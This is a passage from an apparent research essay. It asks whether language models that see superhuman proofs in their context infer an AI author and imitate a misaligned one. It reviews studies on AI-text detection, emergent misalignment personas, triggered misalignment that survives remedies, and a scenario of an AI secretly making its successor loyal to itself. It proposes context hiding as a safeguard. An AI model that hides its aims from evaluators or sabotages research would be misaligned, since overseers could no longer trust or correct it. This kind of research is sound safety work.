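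The figure of 930 is uncertain because it is based on only about ten mistakes. Desai and colleagues also tried 1,000 news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, which no model could have seen in training. Going by Pangram's labels, Opus 5.5 flagged 77% of the AI articles and 3.4% of the human ones. That gives a ratio of only about 23, equivalent to between four and five flawless proofs. Some of the apparent mistakes may be Pangram's, since nobody could verify who wrote the articles. On 200 stories from after the models' training, for which the researchers had reliable labels, accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction.

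For the lemmas, the ratio is probably smaller than for essays or stories, because a proof leaves its author fewer choices of wording. It also can't be multiplied by itself twelve times, because if one author wrote the whole file, the second proof will share the style of the first and add little new evidence. But even with the smaller ratio of 23, a short chain of subtasks could look like an AI's work well before the quality of the results becomes suspicious.

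All of these models answered a direct question about authorship, whereas nobody asks the mathematician's model who wrote the file. The way the researchers asked greatly affected judgments about who supplied the ideas. With a bare question, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly credited an AI with the ideas in 36% of documents where an AI had supplied only the prose. With definitions, structured reasoning and a joint question about prose and ideas, this fell to 3%. Its accuracy on prose hardly changed, from 88% to 90%. Recognising AI prose therefore seems to need little deliberation, but judging separately where the ideas came from seems to need more. A model proving a lemma might let AI-sounding prose affect its guess about who did the mathematics.

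The explanations are also a better guide to which cues the models notice than to which cues decide their verdicts. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon agreed on who had the ideas in 97 to 98% of cases. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, their lists of evidence scored 0.85 to 0.92, but the factors they named as decisive scored only 0.54 to 0.64. A separate Opus 5.5 run judged the overlap, and human annotators checked a sample of its judgments.

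The study's models were mostly assistants that companies had trained beyond plain prediction, so the results may not apply to the raw predictors that Hubinger and colleagues mainly discuss. Its documents were ordinary reviews, essays and stories, not work beyond human ability. The results are good evidence that models recognise the style of AI text, but they don't show whether a model would notice that twelve proofs are too good to be human work.

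### How the date changes the odds

A language model often can't identify an AI author from the quality of a text without knowing its date. In the chess example from Hubinger and colleagues, the same strong game suggests human players in 1990 but a computer in 2022, because computers had come to play that well far more often. Similarly, a flawless file of hard lemmas from 2015 can't be the work of an AI assistant, because no assistant could write one then, but AI authorship becomes more plausible for later files as AI gets better at mathematics.

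Hubinger and colleagues point out that language models don't read their training text in chronological order, so a predictor often has to infer when a text was written as well as who wrote it. The mathematician's undated file could therefore look more like an AI's work simply because it cites a recent paper.

Desai and colleagues tested how much dates matter by changing every year in 190 documents to 2026. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on either prose or ideas, about as many as changed when the same prompt was run twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI and one to human, compared with eight to AI and three to human when the unchanged text was rerun.

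The strong models mention dates in their explanations. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text to be older than language models. When it made the same argument about texts with human ideas and AI prose, it judged only 35% of the prose correctly, compared with its usual 80%. The date may have misled it, or it may have cited the date mainly when the style gave little evidence. The experiment with changed years favours the second explanation, but it only moved dates to 2026 and didn't test whether an old date could make an AI's text pass as human.

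These results are compatible with the chess example. The style of the documents usually revealed their authors regardless of the date, but a game of chess has no prose style. Dates should matter most when a result's quality is the only evidence of who produced it, as with a proof written only in symbols.

### A web with more AI authors

The prior odds also depend on how much text AIs write. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that in FineWeb and Nemotron, two large collections of training text, the estimated probability that text was AI-written was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose sharply. A model trained on such text has reason to think an AI is more likely to have written a recent document than an old one.

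Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by an AI. They ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from snapshots of the web since 2019, then corrected for the detectors' error rates in different languages and kinds of site. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share ranges from about 12% on the most heavily linked sites to 27% on the least linked. Each snapshot includes old pages, so the share among new pages is almost certainly higher.

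The share of AI-written text is higher in some recent scholarly writing. The detector Pangram labelled as AI-written 770 of the 1,559 peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected from journals in autumn 2026. It gave the same label to 30 of 120 language-processing papers from four days in October. These counts come from one detector and are not corrected for its errors, and language-processing researchers may use AI more than most researchers do.

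If the model started from the 24% figure, the prior odds of an AI author would be about 1 to 3. With a likelihood ratio of 2 for each flawless proof, an AI would become the more likely author after the second lemma. With the 12% figure for heavily linked sites, that would take three lemmas. Neither figure quite fits a private research file, and both include pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. But they suggest that the earlier assumption of 1 to 1,000 is low for a document from 2026.

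If mathematicians routinely have an AI assistant check each lemma before they save it, flawless working files will become common among people too, and a flawless file will be weaker evidence against a human author. But these human authors are working with an AI, so a model that classifies every author as either human or AI will handle their files badly.

### Which AI the evidence suggests

A model can use a text's style to guess which AI wrote it. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts written by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. However, it rarely recognised the exact model, and its knowledge was out of date. It identified the exact model about half the time for three models released before mid-2025, but never for any of the 24 models from 2026. It usually chose an older model from the same company. The strongest models also attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi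 K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output.

AI style therefore tends to suggest that a familiar assistant wrote the text, even when the real author is a newer or different AI. Superhuman quality can weaken that inference, because work that is too good for any known assistant is evidence that none of them wrote it.

In the earlier example, the odds stayed at nine to one in favor of an ordinary assistant over a misaligned AI, because both always wrote flawless proofs. Suppose instead that an ordinary assistant gets each proof right only 80% of the time, while a more capable misaligned AI always gets it right. After twelve flawless proofs, the odds favor the misaligned AI by about 1.6 to 1. A newer, better assistant would explain the proofs just as well, but a model can only guess how much assistants have improved since its training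 ended.

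## Whether the inferred author changes what the model writes next

A model can recognise an AI's writing very well and still not use this when it writes the next proof. The mathematician's file becomes dangerous only if the model fits its writing to the author it infers, and that author is an AI that would do harm. There is fairly good evidence that models fit their writing to the context, at least when the context is bad. The evidence about which AI they would imitate is weaker, and most of it comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

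### Playing at the level of the game so far

The clearest early demonstration comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models saw each game only as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules or the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character.

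A beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position, so a model predicts moves better if it can estimate how good the players are. Karvonen looked for such an estimate by training a probe, a simple classifier, on a network's internal activity. The probe had to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights.

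He then changed the estimate to see whether the model would play differently. He averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and called the difference a skill vector. During a game, he could add this vector to the model's activity or subtract it. The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

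| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games that began with random moves are closest to the mathematician's case, because the context alone changed how the model played. The larger model's win rate fell from about 70% to 17%. Unfamiliar positions probably explain part of the drop, but adding the skill vector reversed half of it, so the model could have played those positions much better than it did. The probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Apparently the model played badly because people who make random moves usually go on to make more bad ones.

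### A model's own mistakes

Karvonen's models were tiny and trained only to predict, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found something similar in much larger models that companies had trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers could control what share of the model's earlier replies was wrong by replacing them with their own. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

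The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes. But they also got worse when it did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and describe it as a drift toward "a personality that makes errors".

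An inferred author could explain this result, but a model could also continue a pattern of wrong totals without representing anybody who produced them. The models did copy patterns unrelated to ability. When the history contained only bare answers, some stopped writing out their reasoning, although the instructions told them to think step by step. Karvonen's experiment is better evidence that an estimate of the author affects what the model writes, because he changed the estimate without changing the text.

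The effect probably extends beyond sums. Sinha and colleagues read another group's annotated records of failed runs by AI agents and estimated how many of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The share was about 20% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They caution that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such tasks are correct.

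The Qwen3 models were an exception in "thinking" mode, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may orient a model less toward continuing its context and more toward getting the task right. They also found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

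This is good news for the mathematician, since a model that can prove her lemmas is probably of this kind. But I wouldn't put too much weight on it, because the next sum needs only one number from the previous turn. The proof of Lemma 7 has to use Lemmas 2 and 5, so the model can't treat the file as irrelevant.

### Whether models also match upwards

Both studies mostly show that a bad context makes a model worse. A good context did little more than restore what the model could already do. In the sums, a history without mistakes gave the best score the model could reach. In chess games that started normally, adding the skill vector raised the larger model's win rate by less than three percentage points. Karvonen suggests there was little room for improvement because the average rating in the training games was 1690, already above the model's own level.

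Neither study put superhuman work in the context. A model can improve its writing to match such work only if it has ability that it doesn't normally show. A model trained only to predict text might have some unused ability, if it usually writes proofs the way an average mathematician would. An assistant already trained further to do its best probably has less. Chess would allow an easy test, in which each game starts with twenty moves by the strongest available program instead of twenty random ones.

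The mathematician would welcome upward matching alone, since it would give her better proofs. It becomes dangerous only if the model also takes on other traits of the inferred author, such as aims.

### An internal signal for "I wrote this"

Researchers have found an internal estimate of authorship as well as of skill. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small chat model from Meta one text at a time and asked whether it had written each one. In three of four datasets, it gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to a person's in 57% to 66% of cases. In the fourth, it did no better than chance. The base model did no better than chance in any of the four, so the chat model had presumably learned its own style during further training.

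Ackerman and Panickssery then took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had attributed correctly. They subtracted the model's internal activity on the human texts from its activity on its own texts. Adding the resulting vector in the middle layers of the network made the model say it had written every text, and subtracting the vector made it say it had written none. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the unaltered model guessed a journalist. With the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" When the researchers removed the vector from the model's internal activity altogether, the share of texts that the model said it had written fell from about 50% to under 30%.

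In another test, they added the vector only while the model read the text, not while it answered. This also changed its verdict, so how a model represents a text's source while reading can affect what it does afterwards. In all of these tests, though, the model only talked about authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't measure whether it went on to write better or worse, or with different aims, as Karvonen did for skill by measuring win rates.

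The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it in the opposite direction were unpleasant or technically complex. The model might therefore take a page of dense number theory for someone else's work even if it wrote the page itself, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from one small model and short texts.

### Superhuman work without an AI author

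A model may be able to write twelve flawless proofs without predicting that their author is an AI. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways a model trained only to imitate people could outperform them. It can average out their random errors and answer each question the way the relevant specialist would. It can also fill in the gaps between what different people know, start from better assumptions about the world's structure, or pick up knowledge that people use but can't state.

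Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can average out players' errors in chess. They trained models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than a chosen limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how a model chooses from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicted for that move, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

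The reason is simple arithmetic. If k players contribute equally to the training data, a perfect imitator's prediction is their average:

f(move | position) = (1/k) × the sum, over all players, of fᵢ(move | position)

At temperature 1, the model's expected score is the average of the players' scores, so it can't exceed the best player's score. At a low temperature, the model mostly picks the move that the players as a group choose most often. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves at random. The model then gives the best move a probability of 40% and each worse move 10%. At temperature 1, it finds the best move 40% of the time, like the players, but at a temperature near 0 it finds it almost every time.

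The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If half of the players make the same mistake, a model at low temperature will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of variety explains why their third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't outperform them. They found that moves in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the other two.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got an even larger effect with invented facts. They generated text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts and made different errors about the rest. A small language model trained on that text answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert. The paper also describes how a model could combine facts from two experts to answer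 a question that neither could answer alone, much as a cryptographer and a lawyer might work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

These results are good evidence that a model can produce superhuman output without predicting an AI, but they don't reach very far above human ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. According to Cunningham, averaging and specialisation can easily make a model more accurate overall than the best single person. To beat a panel in which the best person for each question answers it, a model would need one of the other three mechanisms, and he found little evidence of models doing this. Such a panel is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by the max-human level, so pooled imitation may well stay below that level.

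However, the mathematician's problem begins when the model reads the proofs back, and the objection concerns only how it writes them. A model that finds the best move twelve times in a row by majority vote produces a record that no single player in its data would be likely to produce. If a player finds the best move 40% of the time and an AI always does, each best move multiplies the odds that the author is an AI rather than that player by 2.5, and twelve multiply them by about 60,000. Low temperature is a form of selection, so the no-drift result doesn't apply. People also normally run these models at low temperature, and the documentation for the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues used recommends 0.6 and 0.7.

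A group of people could also have written the text, as with a textbook, but that is less plausible for a file that looks like one person's working notes.

Cunningham uses a thought experiment to show another way to get superhuman text without a superhuman author. Suppose a model has learned a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If it is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the same wrong answer an astronomer would. But if it is asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give the true position, because the record depends on where Venus was, not on what the observer believed. This has no obvious equivalent for a proof, because somebody has to think of the proof.

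### What a predicted AI does

If the model concludes that an AI wrote the lemmas, what it predicts next depends on what it has learned about AIs. It has two bodies of text to learn from, and one is text that AIs wrote. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages now contain some AI-written text, and presumably most of it comes from ordinary assistants doing what somebody asked. When the next request is to prove a theorem, this text is the relevant precedent, and it suggests that an AI author would simply prove the theorem.

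The other body of text is what people have written about AIs, including a great deal of fiction and research about machines that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how much this text matters. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary web text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

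The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

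| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence that a predictor told to write as an AI will do what its training data leads it to expect of AIs. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how often a capable model would misbehave. The differences between the models are more informative. Ordinary discussion of AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, and a small amount of text about good AIs lowered it by much more than that. Extra text about bad AIs had a modest effect, which didn't carry over to new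 situations.

Some of this effect survives the training that turns a predictor into an assistant. After identical training of this kind, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model originally trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AIs. The model given extra documents about bad AIs throughout its original training now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones, and they could afford only one training run of each kind, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

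The scenarios identified the model as an AI but gave no sign that it was unusually capable, so they leave out the part of the argument that matters most for the lemmas. Text by AIs far better than any known assistant is scarce in the training data, while text about them is common, and much of it portrays them as dangerous. One passage that Tice and colleagues used to write their questions comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a very capable AI secretly works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. A model that has ruled out every familiar assistant as the author might rely on descriptions like this one, but it seems at least as natural for it to infer a newer version of a familiar assistant. As assistants get better at mathematics and more of their work reaches the web, excellent proofs should become weaker evidence that the author resembles the AIs in fiction.

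Even a misaligned author would write a correct proof most of the time, because sabotage is useless to it if anyone notices. In the earlier example, the probability that the author was a misaligned AI was 8% after twelve flawless lemmas. If such an AI would sabotage one proof in twenty, the chance that the next proof is sabotaged is 0.4%, or one in 250. That risk may be tolerable for a theorem about prime numbers, but not across thousands of steps of safety research.

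### How models switch character

Some of the strongest evidence that a model can take on a different character comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained a model to write code with security holes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The general misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned more from what the code implied about its author than from the code itself.

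The 2026 paper found that this character was already present in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, before the harmful training began. Training on four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same small set of internal directions. Blocking those directions during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

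*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training in four open models strengthened similar features, linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features by hand produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. So the character a model adopts after harmful training may come more from text about human villains than from text about AI, and the model could adopt it without inferring an AI author.

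The security-course result suggests that a file of correct proofs does not push a model toward such a character, because the harm in that case came from signs of bad intent, and the lemmas contain none. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment even though the rewards involved no harmful content.

Most of these experiments also changed the model by training it, whereas the mathematician only adds text to a context. Bad examples in the context may be enough without training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title reports that narrow examples in the context can produce broadly misaligned models. Those models would be matching bad conduct in the context, much as models matched low skill in the chess games and the sums. It is harder to tell whether good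 work in the context, such as the lemmas, can also change what a model writes without training.

### Assistants that already write as an AI

Most people use language models through chat assistants, which write as an AI from the first word. On one common view, which Anthropic's Alignment Science blog called the persona selection model in 2026, further training selects one character, the assistant, from the many that the raw predictor learned to imitate. Twelve flawless proofs therefore can't shift the model's inference from a human author to an AI author, but they could still affect which AI the model takes itself to be.

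The simplest possibility is that the inference changes nothing, and an assistant that sees twelve good replies under its own name writes a thirteenth good one. Ackerman and Panickssery found that when all texts were trimmed to the same length, their chat model could still tell its own writing from a person's but mostly not from another AI's. If a model can't tell other AIs' good work from its own, and its own character is the one its developers trained, then inferring an AI author is harmless and perhaps helpful.

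That depends on the trained character being the same in every context, which may not be true. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) on models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained certain words or resembled their harmful training data. Standard remedies, such as mixing in harmless data or training on it afterwards, made these models look fine in general tests, but they were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training.

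This points to a different danger for the mathematician. Companies train models on long series of automatically checked tasks, and *Knowingly Wrong* cites other work in which models that learned to cheat in such training became misaligned more broadly. Her file, with its numbered subtasks and instructions to return only the proof, looks much more like that training than like a conversation. If a model learned to misbehave there, the file's format might trigger that behavior regardless of the proofs' quality. This is speculation, but it requires fewer steps than inferring a misaligned author from superhuman quality.

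Asking the model may also be a poor way to find out whether the inferred author affects what it writes. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the trained models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned. Others produced harmful answers but still identified as aligned AI systems. A model's description of its character can therefore differ from how it acts.

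### An experiment on the whole path

None of these studies covers the whole process, from superhuman results accumulating in a context to a change in what the model does. An experiment could do so using their methods.

The experiment would start with files of three, six and twelve lemmas, each in four versions. The proofs would either be flawless or have the kinds of gaps that people leave, and the prose would be either a person's or an AI's. All four combinations are needed because AI prose reveals its author long before the quality of the mathematics does. The files would all have the same format and no dates.

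Each file would then get three separate continuations, so that one answer couldn't influence another. In the first, the model would say who wrote the file. In the second, it would prove a new lemma and a proof checker would mark the result, which would show whether models perform better when the preceding work is better. In the third, the next subtask would include a choice that a trustworthy author and a misaligned one would make differently, such as whether to report a weakness in their own method when staying silent would win them more computing time. If flawless proofs raised the rate of bad choices from 1% to 2%, the researchers would need about 2,300 files of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

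A difference between the files still wouldn't show that the inferred author caused it. To test that, the researchers could build a vector for "an AI wrote this" from unrelated texts, much as Ackerman and Panickssery did for "I wrote this", and subtract it while the model reads the twelve proofs. If the bad choices disappeared, the inference about the author was responsible. Adding the vector to a file of ordinary human proofs should then produce the bad choices without any superhuman work. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal for measuring how much language models infer about authors, suggests a related test in which researchers fix the author the model assumes and measure how much worse it predicts text by somebody else. Here, that drop in performance would measure how much the model's predictions of the next proof depend on the inferred author.

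The four models that Tice and colleagues released could be used for a further test. If bad choices come from what a model has read about AIs, they should be most common in the model that read about badly behaved AIs and rare in the one that read about well-behaved AIs. These models are too weak to judge a hard proof, so the files they are given would need a more obvious sign of superhuman work, such as expert answers in forty fields with timestamps a few seconds apart.

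The experiment should include both a raw predictor and the assistant built from it. Hubinger and colleagues' argument applies most directly to the predictor, so if the predictor made no more bad choices after twelve flawless proofs than after twelve flawed ones, there would be much less reason to worry about the assistant. If only the assistant made more bad choices after the flawless proofs, its further training would be the more likely cause.

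## Hiding earlier results from later steps

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, the mathematician can take a precaution that doesn't depend on its outcome: keeping most of the earlier proofs out of the model's context. The model can draw conclusions about who wrote the text only from what is in that context.

### The procedure

Context hiding means running a step in a fresh context that leaves out most earlier results. Before each step, the mathematician lists the earlier results it needs. The proof of Lemma 7 uses Lemmas 2 and 5, so she opens a new context, pastes in those two lemmas with their proofs, and asks for a proof of Lemma 7. She saves the answer in a file that the model never sees as a whole, then starts Lemma 8 in another new context.

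In the running example, the prior odds of an AI author are 1 to 1,000 and each flawless proof doubles them. With two proofs visible, the odds are 4 to 1,000. With all twelve visible, they are about 4 to 1. If each step sees only the earlier results it uses, the odds depend on the number of those results, not on how long the project has lasted. If no lemma needs more than two others, the odds will be at most 4 to 1,000 even after a hundred lemmas.

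Hiding achieves less if the model thinks an AI author fairly likely from the start:

| Prior odds of an AI author | Chance of an AI author, two proofs visible | Chance of an AI author, twelve proofs visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 1 to 10 | 29% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 57% | 99.9% |

Hiding earlier results removes evidence that builds up through repetition, but a single page can be enough to reveal an AI's style. The lower of the two likelihood ratios from the tests by Desai and colleagues, about 23 for one document, would raise the odds with two visible proofs from 4:1,000 to 92:1,000, a probability of about 8%. The wording of the request can also reveal that other subtasks exist, so the mathematician should leave out headings such as "Subtask 7 of 12".

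Hiding earlier results can also remove evidence of a human author, such as a proof with a gap in it. If the model had written all the proofs in one context and nobody had selected or corrected them, it would on average assign the same probability to an AI author whichever proofs were visible. Hiding results therefore helps mainly when somebody has selected or repaired them, as the mathematician does when she checks each proof before saving it.

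### Answering subquestions separately

At least two research groups have built systems that hide earlier work from later steps, though neither was trying to control the model's inference about the author. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect how it reached its answer. They used an RLHF-trained model built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

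Suppose a user asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first splits this into two subquestions, asking when each band formed. It answers each one in a new context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestion. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into the subquestion before opening the new context. The model then gives its final answer in a last context that contains the original question and all the subquestions with their answers.

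The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in one context, and with a version in which the model wrote subquestions and answers but kept them all in one context. They tested each method on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. To measure faithfulness, they planted a mistake in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer.

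| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the two subquestion methods is still useful. Both split the question, so most of the difference between them should come from hiding earlier results. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points and cut the effect of the user's wrong suggestion by two-thirds. Some of the effect remained, probably because the user's message was still in the contexts where the model split the question and gave its final answer.

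This is evidence that a cue influences a model's work less when it is left out of the context for most steps, which should also apply to cues about authorship. But the experiment didn't test such cues. The hidden material was mostly short facts that anyone could look up, and the prompts labelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", so the model was openly writing as an AI in every context.

The experiment also shows that it can be hard to list what a subtask needs. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the missing context. When it got no useful answer, it might repeat the question instead of rewriting it.

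### A million moves with almost no history

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer chain of steps, for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks when they wrote out the whole solution themselves.

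Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini make each move in a separate context. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move of another disk, so the only history the model needs is the previous move. The model replied with its move and the new position of the disks, both of which went into the next prompt.

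Even a small error rate would ruin a chain of this length, so the system took a vote on every move. It kept sampling answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes, with k set to 3. If a single answer is right with probability p, and we assume the worst case in which all the wrong answers agree, then

P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If the model gets 999 moves in 1,000 right, then without voting we should expect about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% over the whole puzzle. Long answers were wrong far more often, so the system also discarded any that ran past 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), along with any that were badly formatted. It solved the puzzle without a mistake.

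Voting was practical because each step was so small. Two runs that each make 10,000 moves will rarely match exactly, so a vote among such runs would take a very long time to produce a winner. Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that, at the same error rate, steps of 10,000 moves would multiply the computation needed for the whole solution by more than ten thousand.

A record of a million moves without an error would be overwhelming evidence against a human author if it were all in one context. But the experiment included at most one earlier move in each call to the model. It shows that hiding earlier results can keep a superhuman record out of the context without harming the work, at least when the next step needs very little of that record.

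Meyerson and colleagues didn't show that hiding earlier results changed who the model inferred the author to be. Every prompt began by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and they didn't measure this inference. They argue that narrow steps have safety benefits because they limit what each model can see, make it harder for models to collude and allow the use of small models, but they didn't test this argument.

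Even in this puzzle, the current position is evidence about the hidden moves. The 20 disks have about 3.5 billion legal arrangements, and only about one in 3,300 lies on the shortest solution. A model that recognised such an arrangement would have some evidence that the play so far had been flawless. Similarly, a model may be able to infer from an ambitious and perfectly stated lemma what kind of work led to it, even if that work is hidden.

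### Where hiding breaks down

Hiding earlier results doesn't help when a later step needs a result that is itself beyond human work. For example, specialists had failed to prove the seventh lemma for forty years. Any later step that uses its proof has to include that proof, which raises the odds of an AI author from 1:1,000 to 10:1 even if every other lemma is hidden. The mathematician could include only the lemma's statement, but that is a form of summarisation and has its own problems.

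Hiding earlier results also works badly for some kinds of thinking. Someone searching for a proof remembers what she has tried and why it failed. If each fresh context leaves out the failed attempts, the model may repeat them, and if each one includes them, the context grows much as before. The Hanoi experiment avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only execution. They leave open whether some important tasks can't be split finely enough, or at a reasonable cost.

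In a preliminary experiment, models both proposed the splits and voted on them. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. However, unlike most new theorems, multiplication can be broken into parts by a well-known method.

The last step is often the hardest one to hide earlier results from. In the Hanoi puzzle, a program could add each move to a list, but the proof of the mathematician's theorem still needs all twelve lemmas. Combining the lemmas in stages doesn't reduce their effect. Suppose the model merges them three at a time into four longer results, then uses those to prove the theorem. Each merged result contains three flawless proofs and has a likelihood ratio of 8, so the four together multiply the odds by 4,096, as the twelve separate lemmas did. To avoid showing the model all twelve proofs, the mathematician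 would have to write the final proof herself or leave some of the twelve out.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

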